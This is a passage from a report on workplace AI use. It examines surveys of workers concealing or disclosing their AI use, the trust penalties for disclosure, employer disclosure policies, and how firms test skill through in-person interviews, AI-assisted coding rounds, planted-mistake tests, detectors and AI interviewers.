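If these figures are right, many employers overestimate their staff. But Mealha does not explain how Use.AI found its respondents, who seem to use AI more than most workers do. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, about 55% of American workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 kinds of task. If only 55% use AI at all, 64% cannot have used it for work beyond their abilities. AI use may be higher in the other countries and may have grown since March, but Use.AI's sample probably also contains too many AI enthusiasts.

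*Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of American employees use AI at least weekly. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,010 American workers in September 2025. Among those who had heard of AI in the workplace, 23% did at least some of their work with it and 43% did none.

The promotion figure matters most to employers but is hard to interpret. Workers can only guess why their employer promoted them, and "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a corrected paragraph to an entire analysis. Mealha does not say how many of the 19% would also struggle without AI, so it is unclear whether AI mostly helped capable people get ahead or employers have mostly been promoting people who depend on it.

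### What each survey asked

Depending on how a survey words its question, "could not" can mean that people lacked the skill, lacked the time or did not think the result worth the hours. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) and Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) give figures similar to Use.AI's, and both companies sell AI to employers. The table compares them with Anthropic's study of its own staff and the Census Bureau's survey.

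| Survey | People asked | Answer | Likely meaning of "could not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use.AI | 9,684 workers | 64% had used AI for work they could not have done independently | Lacked the skill, the time or a colleague's help |
| OpenAI | 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies | 75% could complete tasks they previously could not perform | Mostly lacked the skill |
| Microsoft | 20,000 office and other knowledge workers who use AI | 58% were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier | Any of the three |
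| Anthropic | 132 of its engineers and researchers | 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened otherwise | Mostly not worth the hours |
| U.S. Census Bureau | American workers who had used AI in the past week | 31% saved one to two hours | Lacked the time |

For some of Use.AI's respondents, AI may have replaced help from a colleague. Use.AI's question seems to be about skill, but someone who relied on a colleague's help could not do the work independently either. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that half of employees have used AI instead of working with colleagues or supervisors. In a CNBC poll run by SurveyMonkey (2026), a quarter of workers who use AI said they had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them.

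OpenAI's question comes closest to measuring missing skill. Its examples include programming and automating spreadsheets, but also designing custom chatbots and AI agents, which hardly anyone could have done before the tools existed. OpenAI also did not check how well people performed their new tasks. It reports that messages about coding from staff outside engineering, IT and research grew by an average of 36% in six months, which shows that more people were trying to code but not how many succeeded.

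Microsoft's 58% figure includes some ordinary learning, because another year in the job, as well as a better AI model, can help people produce work they could not have produced a year ago. It also leaves out everyone who never uses AI at work. If 58% of the 55% of Americans who have used AI at work gave the same answer, that would be about 32% of all workers, half of Use.AI's figure. Even this may be too high, because Microsoft surveyed only knowledge workers.

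Anthropic's figure is a share of work, not of people, so it cannot be compared directly with the others. It is also rough, because staff chose from ranges such as 20–40%. The questionnaire began by asking for their names, and they may not have been entirely frank with their employer about how useful its own product is. In interviews, though, some described gaining abilities. One who had been "scared to touch stuff I'm less of an expert on" could now work on databases and on the parts of a program that users see.

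Independent surveys have mostly not asked whether workers could do their tasks without AI. The Census Bureau asked how many more hours people would have needed without AI, which someone who could not have done the work at all cannot sensibly answer. Epoch AI, a research institute, surveyed a representative sample of 2,021 American adults in March 2026 and asked workers whether AI had changed their tasks. Among those who used AI at least as much for work as for personal matters, 27% said it had replaced some of their existing tasks. This does not show whether they could have done any new tasks without AI.

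In a later survey of 1,106 employed adults, Epoch AI found that AI rarely did most or all of a task. But even a little help can supply knowledge or skill that a worker lacks. Fortune (2026) describes a 70-year-old who works in the electrical department of a Florida store and consults an AI assistant about once an hour, when customers ask about supplies he does not know well. He thinks his job would suffer without it, because he would have to say "I don't know" much more often.

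Survey results differ on whether such dependence is a problem. SurveyMonkey concludes that AI users "show no signs of overreliance", and 86% of Microsoft's respondents said they treated AI's output as a starting point. But in the Melbourne survey, 66% of employees had used AI output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI. These answers may all be true, since someone who usually checks AI's output may still have skipped the check once. People are also poor judges of their own overreliance, because they don't know how many of the AI's mistakes they missed.

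### How many workers hide their use of AI

A survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Are your employees lying to you?* HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?* (2025) reports that 57% of the employees admitted to concealing how they use AI at work. Melbourne Business School says that more than half had avoided revealing when they used AI and had presented AI-generated content as their own.

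Anyone who hides their use of AI also doesn't mention it, so the share of people who don't mention it should be at least as large as the share who hide it. Yet only 39% of Use.AI's respondents had submitted AI-assisted work without mentioning it. The difference must come from who answered, when they answered or how they understood the question, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how common secrecy is.

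Workers may also hide their AI use because it breaks company rules, even if they have the skill to do the work without it. In the Melbourne survey, 70% used free public AI tools but only 42% used tools from their employer. Almost half had broken company policy, for example by putting sensitive information into a public tool. Glean, which sells AI software to companies, found that 36% of the workers who gained most from AI hid how much it helped them, and 54% used unapproved tools or broke the rules for approved ones.

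Fewer workers seem to be admitting that they misrepresent their use or knowledge of AI. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an annual survey for WalkMe, a company that sells AI software to businesses. The 2026 survey covered 2,037 working Americans. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026, and the share who admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% to 28.3%.

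Both falls are too large to be due to chance if the 2025 survey was of similar size. Workers may have become more honest, but they may also have changed their idea of what counts as passing off AI's work as their own. If everyone in an office knows that everyone uses AI, a worker who sends a report without mentioning AI may not feel they are claiming to have written it alone. WalkMe attributes the falls to workers "becoming more comfortable" with AI.

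Admissions of hiding AI use and of exaggerating knowledge of AI also fell by similar proportions, about a third and just over a third. A single change could explain both falls, such as a more confident workforce, a different mix of respondents or less willingness to admit anything embarrassing. The falls are therefore weak evidence that employers now know more about how their staff work.

### Why admissions are weak evidence in both directions

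People tend to give answers that make them look good, even in anonymous surveys, a tendency psychologists call social desirability bias. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, tested for it by asking 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. If the higher figure is right, about a third of the students who used AI denied it.

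The researchers then asked undergraduates to explain the gap. Most of their explanations involved shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work, according to the University of Chicago. But KQED points out that students may also overestimate how many of their peers use AI. These students are also not employees, and a student who uses AI may be breaking an exam rule.

Better survey methods may not solve this. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of social desirability bias in surveys and experiments, warns that attempts to get honest answers can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. A worker who is repeatedly assured of secrecy before a question about AI may conclude that answering honestly is risky.

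When employers want people to use AI, workers have a reason to exaggerate how much it helps them, and Hale reports that some do. In the WalkMe survey, 45% of the youngest workers admitted pretending to be more skilled with AI than they were, compared with 13% of baby boomers. The same employee could tell a director that AI has transformed their work and still tell a client that they wrote the report themselves.

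Even honest people may be wrong about what they could have done without AI, because they never tried. Anthropic cites research by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI sped up their work on code they knew well. A marketing manager who has never tried to write a program has even less experience to judge from. They might assume that they could never have learned, or that they could have managed with a little more time.

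Surveys can therefore show that many workers feel dependent on AI and do not always mention it, but not how many employees an employer has misjudged.

### What workers risk by telling their employer

Workers who do not disclose their AI use may be responding sensibly to how others judge them. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, describe 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. People who disclosed using AI consistently earned less trust than people who did not. A positive view of technology reduced the effect only slightly. The effect occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

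Trust fell even further when someone else revealed the AI use. A worker who wants to keep a manager's trust must therefore weigh a small, certain loss against a larger one that may never happen. Suppose disclosing costs d points of trust, being exposed costs e points, and the chance of exposure is q. Silence costs q × e on average, so it is the better choice if

q < d / e.

If a worker loses 10 points for disclosing AI use and 25 for being found out, staying silent loses fewer points on average as long as the chance of being found out is below 40%. The chance is often that low for a single piece of writing. In the cover-letter study by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, recruiters did no better than guessing at identifying which letters were written with ChatGPT's help.

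A worker who regularly uses AI without disclosing it takes this risk many times. If each report carries a 5% chance of exposure, the chance of being exposed at least once in 20 reports is about 64%. If disclosing loses trust only the first time, a worker who discloses is better off over the 20 reports. But workers may not consider future reports when deciding whether to disclose their AI use in the current one.

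In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann examine why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They asked people to write about someone's use of AI, sorted the concerns that came up, and tested these in an experiment. Disclosure made people see the worker's methods as less typical for that kind of work. They then saw the worker as less committed to the job, and the work as a less authentic reflection of the worker's own judgement. People may partly have given these answers to justify a distrust they already felt, so the answers are weaker evidence about causes than about the loss of trust itself.

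If workers are penalised for disclosing AI use mainly because the method is unfamiliar, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes normal. Doubts about commitment and authenticity could last longer, because AI reduces the effort people put into a task. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade. They are less definite about the role of doubts about ability, since disclosure can suggest either that a worker has become more capable or that they rely on AI too much.

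The wording of the disclosure makes some difference. In spring 2026 Atlassian, which sells software for teams, asked 961 American knowledge workers to evaluate the same email summarising a business proposal. Senders who admitted using AI risked seeming lazy. Saying that they had used it to help the team weakened this impression but did not remove it.

Workers can avoid being judged for using AI by not disclosing it. According to EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work*, those who don't disclose can still appear to follow accepted practice. Workers who do disclose may then look worse than colleagues who use AI just as much but don't say so.

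### When workers distrust the company

Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers (2026) found that mistrust of the organisation discourages workers from being open about their use of AI (described in USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?*).

One reason for mistrust is fear of losing one's job. Even a worker who is sure their manager will not think them lazy might worry about what the company will do once it learns that AI can do half their work. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, told Lichtenberg that a team of ten could shrink to three once its members had passed their knowledge to an AI system. An employee who believes this has a reason to hide how well AI does a task, even one they could do well alone.

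A ResumeBuilder survey of 1,000 American employees fits this explanation. Among workers worried about layoffs, 62.8% had never told their manager that AI was doing the work, according to Caldwell (2026) in *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*. The figure was 74.3% at companies that had already laid people off. Many of these workers had used AI to take over a former colleague's tasks, so they may have been hiding how they coped with the extra work. Companies that lay people off may also differ in other ways that discourage openness. Caldwell was writing for Deel, which sells personnel services.

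### Using less AI when someone can see it

Some workers respond to scrutiny by using AI less instead of hiding their use. In Almog's image-sorting experiment, when the AI disagreed with freelancers' first choice, they switched to its answer 64% of the time in private, but 56% when a human resources specialist could see how often they switched. They made more mistakes as a result of switching less.

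The freelancers spent about two seconds longer on each first choice without becoming more accurate, and they got no better at judging when the AI was wrong. The share who beat the AI's accuracy of 85% fell from 24.7% to 18.5%.

Almog's model shows why a worker might knowingly turn down good advice. Someone who cares only about accuracy should take the AI's answer whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own. Suppose an evaluator gives one point for each percentage point of accuracy but takes off λ points for each percentage point of switching to the AI. To get the best score, the worker should then switch only when their confidence is below

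0.85 − λ.

When freelancers rated one another, λ was about 0.36. Someone who expected such ratings would keep their own answer whenever they were more than 49% sure of it, even though the AI was right 85% of the time.

Almog tried to reassure one group by telling them that the specialist already knew they all had strong records, but they avoided the AI just as much as those who were not told this. Some said the praise had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

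The experiment also tested what workers feared the specialist would think. Each freelancer chose whether their new employer's public feedback would praise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback left out how much they had used AI, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% when they expected it to include whether they had used AI more than average. About 30% of the freelancers who expected this disclosure asked Almog to leave out their AI use.

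This request is better evidence of secrecy than a survey answer, because the freelancers believed it would affect what future employers saw. But Almog had reminded them that heavy AI use might worry those employers, which may have prompted some of them to make it. The freelancers also worked with the firm only briefly, and an employee whose manager has known them for years might worry less.

### What employers should ask workers to disclose

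In the Melbourne survey, only two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and SurveyMonkey found in the third quarter of 2026 that most companies still had no official AI policy. If workers decide for themselves whether to disclose using AI, managers can infer little from a worker's silence. For example, if 60 of 100 employees used AI for a report and only 20 of them say so, 40 of the 80 who say nothing also used it.

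A company could require workers to disclose all their use of AI. BetaNews' *Shadow AI?* recommends adding an "AI assist" note that explains how the worker used AI in a task, and keeping records of prompts and outputs where appropriate. If everyone has to add a note, people who use AI no longer stand out, which should reduce the part of the penalty that comes from AI seeming unusual.

But AI is now part of ordinary office software, so a rule that workers disclose every sentence AI corrected would put a note on almost every document. Use.AI's chief executive, Ihor Herasymov, told Mealha that such a rule would quickly become impractical. Managers would also learn little from it, because a vague note looks much the same whether AI fixed the spelling or wrote the analysis.

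A compulsory rule also needs enforcement. Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure, through AI detectors for example, could make people comply. But a detector with a 5% false positive rate would wrongly accuse 50 people for every 1,000 reports written without AI, and exposure damages trust most. Records of prompts are better evidence, though Almog's results suggest that people may turn down useful help if they know their manager can see those records. If many people ignore the rule, the penalty falls on those who obey it.

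Herasymov prefers a narrower rule, under which workers disclose AI help that "materially shaped the substance of the work". They would disclose that AI generated a significant part of an analysis or program, but not that it corrected spelling. Chief Learning Officer's *The rise of AI shadow culture* similarly argues that employees need not disclose every use of AI but should not conceal meaningful involvement. Herasymov's company benefits from a rule that exempts most everyday AI use, but the distinction is still useful because it focuses disclosure on work where a manager might misjudge someone's skill.

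Workers have to decide for themselves whether AI's contribution was material, and they are trusted less if they decide it was. People who know least about a subject may also be least able to judge this. At the invented firm, an outsider might ask AI to tidy a sales analysis and not notice that it had changed how returned goods were treated. The outsider would then honestly report that AI had only improved the wording.

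A note about AI use is more useful if the worker says what they did and checked. For example, a worker might write, "AI wrote the code; I compared the totals with the accounts but could not check the forecasting method." The manager then knows that a specialist should review the method, and that the forecast is not evidence that the worker could make one alone. But a worker is unlikely to write such a note if the next promotion goes to a colleague who didn't disclose their AI use.

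The remaining option is to require no disclosure and hold whoever submits the work responsible for it. Employers already do this when someone gets help from a colleague or a textbook. Managers do not have to decide how much AI use is too much or run detectors, and honest workers are not penalized for labeling their work as AI-assisted. This works well when mistakes are found quickly and do little harm. If a program crashes, for example, the worker who submitted it has to fix it, even if AI wrote the code.

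Holding workers responsible for the result works badly when they cannot find the mistakes. A person can accept responsibility for a forecast without being able to tell whether it is sound, and blaming them a year later does not undo the investment the firm made based on it. The firm also loses a warning that the work needs a specialist's review. Nor does making workers responsible protect confidential data, so a company still needs to say which AI tools staff may use and what they may put into them.

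An employer can require both disclosure and responsibility. Herasymov, for example, says that people who disclose AI's help must also understand and defend the work. For routine internal work, responsibility alone is probably enough. Disclosure is more useful when mistakes are serious or slow to appear, and when a manager will use the work to decide on a promotion, though workers also have the most to lose by being honest in these cases.

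The University of Arizona quotes Reimann as advising organisations to prepare employees for the loss of trust, whichever policy they choose. He and Schilke also recommend making AI use seem normal and legitimate, which they think could soften the penalty. Permission alone may not be enough, since it was explicit encouragement that made a difference in experiments by Meyers and colleagues. Almog's failed attempt at reassurance suggests that a promise from the personnel department will not be enough either. Workers will probably want to see that colleagues who disclosed their use of AI still got good ratings.

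## How employers test skill when everyone has AI

Before choosing a test, an employer has to decide whether the job requires skill without AI, skill with AI, or both. A salesperson who answers clients' objections face to face has to know the product without AI's help. An office administrator who makes small programs to rename files may need only skill with AI, because anyone can see whether the files have the right names. The leader of a programming team needs both, because they will use AI all day and have to notice when it has designed something badly.

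Employers disagree about whether to allow AI in interviews, even for similar jobs. In a survey by CoderPad, which sells software for coding interviews, 34% of hiring leaders said they did not allow AI in interviews and assessments (cited in Demir, 2026, *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration*). A firm that bans AI in interviews but expects employees to use it from their first day does not test how well candidates work with it.

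### Supervised interviews without AI

The simplest way to measure unaided skill is to test candidates in person, without AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would hold at least one interview round in person to "make sure the fundamentals are there", according to HCAMag's *Google opts for in-person interviews amid surge in AI-aided candidates*. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cheating and Impersonation Prompt Return to In-Person Job Interviews* (2025) reports that Cisco and McKinsey have also returned to in-person interviews, after some candidates used AI to cheat in online assessments and scammers used it to impersonate applicants.

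Online interviews cost less but are easier to cheat in, because a candidate can read out a chatbot's answers. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) describes a survey by the Institute of Student Employers in which 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct during recruitment, including unauthorised use of AI. That figure includes employers who suspected only one case, so it doesn't measure how many candidates cheat. A recruiter in Manchester told the site that delays, filler phrases and unnatural language are signs of cheating. Nervous people and those speaking a second language also pause and use odd phrases, so an interviewer who relies on these signs will reject some honest candidates.

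Some interviewers respond by asking harder questions. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, reports that questions at the largest technology companies have become harder. If interviewers match the difficulty to what candidates who secretly use AI can do, honest candidates look worse than they would have a few years ago.

The evidence that interviews predict performance is older than generative AI. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) cites a 1994 analysis of many studies by McDaniel and colleagues, which found that interviewers judge candidates better in structured interviews, where everyone answers the same planned questions, than in unstructured ones. That result should still hold for unaided skill if candidates don't use AI during the interview, but it does not show how well they will work with AI.

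Interviews also take up staff time. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) describes a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. More than half of the employers had added an interview with a human, which slowed their hiring. In-person interviews also require candidates to travel and give up time, which is hardest on people who live far away or cannot easily take a day off work.

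### Coding interviews with AI

Canva, which makes design software, announced in June 2025 that it expected candidates for several kinds of engineering job to use AI in interviews. Newton explains in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist* that the company had tried its old questions on AI tools, which solved them in seconds. It switched to larger and vaguer problems, such as building a system to control takeoffs and landings at a busy airport. Interviewers watch how candidates clarify the request, which parts they give to the AI and whether they correct its output.

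Canva was still using the format that October, when one of its interviewers, Hörnlund (2025), described common mistakes in *AI Interview Success*. He says some candidates show off their prompting and neglect the task, while others accept whatever the AI produces so they can add more features. He also asks candidates to say what they think before they put an interviewer's question to the AI.

Meta began by testing AI-assisted coding interviews on its own employees in practice sessions, as 404 Media first reported in *Meta Is Going to Let Job Candidates Use AI During Coding Tests*. A spokesperson said it "should be no surprise" that Meta was testing AI in interviews, since its engineers use it, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to let candidates use AI during coding interviews* (2025). In October 2025, Meta replaced one of its two coding rounds with an hour-long exercise in which candidates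 fix faults in an existing program, add a feature and make the program faster. They can consult an AI in a chat window, but it cannot edit the files. Meta is extending the format to all back-end and operations roles in 2026, according to *Inside Meta's New AI-Enabled Coding Round* in dglearning, a newsletter for people preparing for interviews.

Google followed in 2026 with an interview pilot for junior and mid-level engineers on some American teams. Candidates read, correct and improve existing code with the help of Gemini, Google's AI. Brian Ong, Google's vice president of recruiting, said the pilot should make interviews "more reflective of how our teams are operating in the AI era", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews*. Google planned to expand the pilot if it went well, according to *Google's AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026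 Guide)* (2026) by Exponent, a company that sells interview preparation.

Many employers now test both kinds of skill. The table lists three more whose rules for candidates are public: Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems; Sonar, which sells software for checking code; and the dating company Bumble.

| Employer | Where candidates use AI | Where they do not |
|---|---|---|
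| Canva | AI-assisted coding interview | The old screening interview, which the new one replaced |
| Meta | One 60-minute coding round | One traditional coding round |
| Google | Code-reading round (pilot) | Some code-reading tests for managers |
| Datadog | Coding interviews for certain roles, announced in advance | All other live interviews |
| Sonar | Most coding | A very simple problem, to check basic coding |
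| Bumble | An exercise for some software engineers, announced in advance | All other live interviews |

Employers can easily add Sonar's simple problem to their tests. It can show that someone cannot program at all, which is what a firm most needs to know if AI has hidden it. It cannot identify the best programmers.

There is little public evidence that interviews in which candidates use AI predict how well people do the job. Newton writes that Canva's interviews give "strong predictive signals about candidate performance", but he includes no figures and was describing a recent pilot. To check, Canva would have to compare the interview scores of the people it hired with their performance a year or more later. It still wouldn't know whether any of the people it turned down would have done well.

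Candidates can rehearse for these interviews, since employers and coaching companies publish what interviewers like to see. Canva lets candidates use the AI tools they prefer, so a candidate with a better AI may look like a better engineer. Google avoids this by giving everyone Gemini, but then people who know Gemini have an advantage. Newton also found that candidates with little experience of AI often struggled. Rejecting them makes sense if the job requires skill with AI from the start, but not if they could learn it in a month.

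### A take-home test that AI kept beating

A take-home test gives candidates more time and costs the employer less than an interview. But the employer sees only the finished work, so the test stops being useful once AI can do it alone. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes how this happened at Anthropic.

Hume designed a test for engineers who make programs run faster on specialised AI chips. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip and could use AI. Since early 2024, more than 1,000 people have taken some version of it. By May 2025, over half of them would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude. Then Claude Opus 4 beat almost every human result.

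Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a new, two-hour version of the test there. This worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 equalled the best human score, which came from someone who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model. Some colleagues suggested requiring candidates to do much better than Claude did alone. Hume feared that candidates would spend the two hours trying to understand what Claude had already done, and that their best strategy would be to watch Claude work.

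He next tried a problem based on a difficult piece of real work. Claude solved that too, probably because many engineers had written about similar problems. He ended up using puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language. His colleagues could solve them, but Opus 4.5 failed. The puzzles resemble the job less than the original test did, and because stronger models have come out since, this version may also stop working.

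Hume's evidence that the original test predicted performance is anecdotal, though better than most employers offer. The person with by far the highest early score soon found a way round a fault that was blocking the launch of a new model. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university with little on their CVs, and the test gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them. Hume gives no correlation between scores and later performance, and Anthropic never saw how those who failed the test would have done in the job.

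Felix Rieseberg, who has led engineering on several Claude products, dropped coding interviews after finding that Claude was better at them than most applicants, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026).

### Explaining the work

Even when AI could have done a candidate's work, an employer can still learn something from it by asking the candidate about it. Datadog lets candidates use AI to research and structure a take-home assignment but warns them to expect live questions about it. In *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews*, Jenney (2026) describes interviewing candidates for an AI start-up that put no limits on AI in its technical test. He says interviews are now about critical thinking rather than completing the task.

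Employers can measure understanding, which the finished work no longer shows, by asking workers questions about their work. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, a few such questions might have distinguished programmers whose code looked alike but whose quiz scores were far apart.

The interviewer needs to know the subject and to have read the work, so a half-hour conversation may take an hour of a specialist's time. Candidates can also use AI to prepare for the obvious questions, but it is harder to prepare for a change to the problem. For example, a manager might ask what would happen to a sales forecast if the firm's largest customer left in June. To answer, candidates need to work out roughly which figures would change, which they probably can't do if they memorised an explanation without understanding the analysis.

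Some people do excellent work but explain it badly, especially in a second language or under pressure. An employer can reduce this problem by letting candidates point at the file, run the program or take a few minutes to think, and by judging answers on correctness rather than fluency.

### Finding planted mistakes

If a job is mostly checking AI output, the most direct test is to give candidates work that contains mistakes. Google already does something close to this. Exponent describes a candidate for an engineering management job there who received more than 200 lines of broken code in an ordinary document, with no AI and no way to run the program. He had 45 minutes to find the faults, write comments for the author and correct the code. The faults ranged from bad punctuation to mistakes in logic.

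The mistakes chosen for the test determine what it measures. Software can find bad punctuation by itself, so a candidate who finds it has shown little skill. Judging by Ma and colleagues' study, most people would pass a test containing only mistakes visible in the text, and nearly everyone would fail one containing only claims that don't match the figures. An employer therefore needs to include some of each, and should try the test on its own specialists first.

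Candidates who know that a document contains mistakes will also be more suspicious than usual. If three of the ten claims in an analysis are wrong, a candidate who marks all ten as wrong will catch every mistake but would be useless as a checker. The employer should therefore also count the sound claims that each candidate wrongly rejects.

Such tests are easy to run but take effort to write, and the answers can leak. A candidate who secretly has AI can ask it to find the mistakes, so the firm has to supervise the test or use mistakes that depend on facts only it knows. Exponent gives no evidence that Google's version predicts how well managers do the job.

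### Paid trials

Employers can use a trial contract instead of a test. Anaïs Galdin, one of the researchers who studied Freelancer.com, suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a project and offering the rest if it goes well, according to Dartmouth Tuck. The trial shows how the person works with their usual tools. It doesn't matter if AI did much of the work, as long as the person will have the same tools for the other 90%.

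Suppose a client pays three freelancers £100 each to do the first tenth of a £1,000 project, then keeps the best one for the rest. This costs £200 more than choosing one person at the start, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of wasting the £1,000 by more than about 20 percentage points.

A trial can mislead if the first tenth of the work is easier than the rest. The outsider at the invented firm might clean the data and draw the charts perfectly, then fail when someone has to decide whether last year's sales are a fair guide to next year's. Trials also suit freelancers better than employees, because few people with a steady job can take a week off to try out for another. Galdin offers the idea as advice and has not tested it.

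### Software that claims to detect AI

Detection software estimates whether AI wrote a text. It costs very little per application, but it does not measure skill, and candidates can evade it by rewriting the text or asking the AI for a less typical style.

How far an employer can trust the software depends on how often it misses letters that AI wrote, how often it flags letters that AI did not write, and how many applicants use AI. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written letters and 5% of the rest. If 600 of 1,000 applicants used AI, it flags 540 of them and 20 of the others, so nearly all the flagged applicants used AI. If only 50 used AI, it flags 45 of them and about 48 of the others, so about half the flagged applicants did not use AI. Real detectors may do better or worse, and a supplier's single figure for "accuracy" does not reveal either error rate. An employer would need to test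 the software on letters from people like its own applicants.

Even accurate detection may be useless for choosing staff. In the case with 600 AI users, suppose that half the applicants are skilled and that skilled and unskilled applicants use AI equally often. Rejecting everyone the detector flags would remove 280 of the 500 skilled applicants and 280 of the 500 unskilled ones, so half of those remaining would still be skilled.

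Detecting AI use makes more sense when an employer has banned AI for a particular test and wants to know who broke the rule. Datadog, for example, has no reason to look for it in CVs and cover letters, because applicants may use AI to help with both as long as the contents are true.

People make similar mistakes without software. Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, reports that 90% of recruiters admit they have turned away real candidates they thought were AI. The figure doesn't measure how many candidates were affected, since it includes recruiters who made the mistake only once.

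### Whether cheap interviews can replace the cover letter

Many employers rely on written applications because interviewing every applicant costs too much. If AI could interview people cheaply, employers could hear from far more applicants and depend less on cover letters, which AI has made harder to interpret. Jabarian and Henkel tested part of this idea with a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms.

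The company received 70,884 applications for entry-level jobs, of which 67,056 were eligible, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment. It randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. The AI covered the same list of topics as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. Applicants also took a test of language and analytical skills. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

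| Result | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that covered the required topics fully | 39% | 42% |
| Median time from interview to offer, for people hired remotely | 2.6 days | 6.7 days |

Applicants interviewed by AI were also 17% more likely to be hired and still in the job a month later, although recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. The extra hires do not seem to have been worse. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were slightly more likely to stay for a month, and in a later version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found no decline in the productivity of those hired. Without this evidence, the higher offer rate could mean only that recruiters were more lenient when reviewing interviews they had not conducted.

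The savings from using AI were limited. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview in the Philippines costs about $2.50 with a recruiter and between $1.30 and $3 with AI, depending on the supplier. In a high-wage country, an interview with a recruiter would cost more than $6. Recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted, which cancelled out the time saved in arranging them.

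Recruiters also trusted interviews conducted by the AI less. An interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 7 percentage points when the AI had conducted the interview, compared with about 10 points when a recruiter had. Recruiters also gave more weight to the language test after AI interviews.

The experiment is good evidence that AI can ask the questions in a simple interview. It is weaker evidence that such interviews can replace written signals such as cover letters, because it did not compare the two and every applicant also took a test. The jobs required conversation, so the interview was close to a sample of the work. A conversation would reveal less about whether someone can analyse sales records. Applicants at home could also have used a chatbot to suggest answers.

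Another study, which Melancon (2026) describes in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, found that AI interviewers save time but cannot tell when candidates exaggerate. An employer who wants to identify people who only seem skilled would still need a knowledgeable person to ask difficult questions, perhaps after AI has interviewed everyone and narrowed the field.

### Who gains from credentials and personal contacts

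An employer that distrusts applications and cannot afford better tests may rely instead on things it can verify, such as a degree, a past employer or a recommendation from someone it knows. Galdin expects evidence of past work to matter more and suggests that freelance websites use AI to highlight people who have done similar jobs. Employers on Freelancer.com were already giving more weight to reputation in 2024.

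A licence or a degree with supervised exams is evidence of unaided skill at the time of the exam. A portfolio made since 2023 has the same weakness as a cover letter, because AI may have done much of it. Past results, such as a program that customers have used for two years, show that somebody kept it working. A good reference comes from a person who saw the candidate handle many tasks, but a former manager may be generous to a friend or glad to see a weak employee leave. Employers can collect all these records quickly, but workers need years to acquire them, which makes the records hard to fake and puts beginners at a disadvantage.

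Suppose 500 people apply to the invented firm, and 100 of them have a well-known degree or a contact there. Sixty of those 100 are skilled, as are 160 of the other 400. If the firm considers only the first group, 60% of its candidates are skilled, compared with 44% of all applicants. The firm may be satisfied with that, even though it has ignored 160 of the 220 skilled applicants.

Established workers gain, as do graduates of famous universities and people with friends or relatives in the field, while beginners, migrants, career changers and the self-taught lose. Workers who have used AI to move into a new field and become good at it also lose, because their job titles and degrees still belong to the old one. AI may have helped them do the new work while also making it harder to convince anyone that they can do it.

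Employers that don't test applicants properly also lose out if their rivals do. Through its take-home test, Anthropic found strong engineers with little experience on paper, whom a firm looking only at CVs would have missed. Such a test helps newcomers more than a ban on AI in cover letters does, because it gives them another way to show what they can do.

### Appraisal and promotion

Employers have more evidence about their own staff than about applicants. Failures are especially informative, since each mistake by the AI tests an employee much as a deliberately planted error would. When a report turns out to be wrong, a manager can find out whether the employee noticed the error before the client did, could trace its cause, and corrected similar reports without being asked.

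As AI improves, managers get fewer chances to see whether workers can catch its mistakes. If an analyst produces 20 reports a year and AI makes a serious mistake in one in ten, the manager gets about two chances a year. If AI makes such a mistake in one report in 100, the manager gets about one chance every five years. A firm that needs people who can catch these mistakes may have to test them by planting mistakes in their work. It should tell staff that it does this, and remove the planted mistakes before anyone relies on the work.

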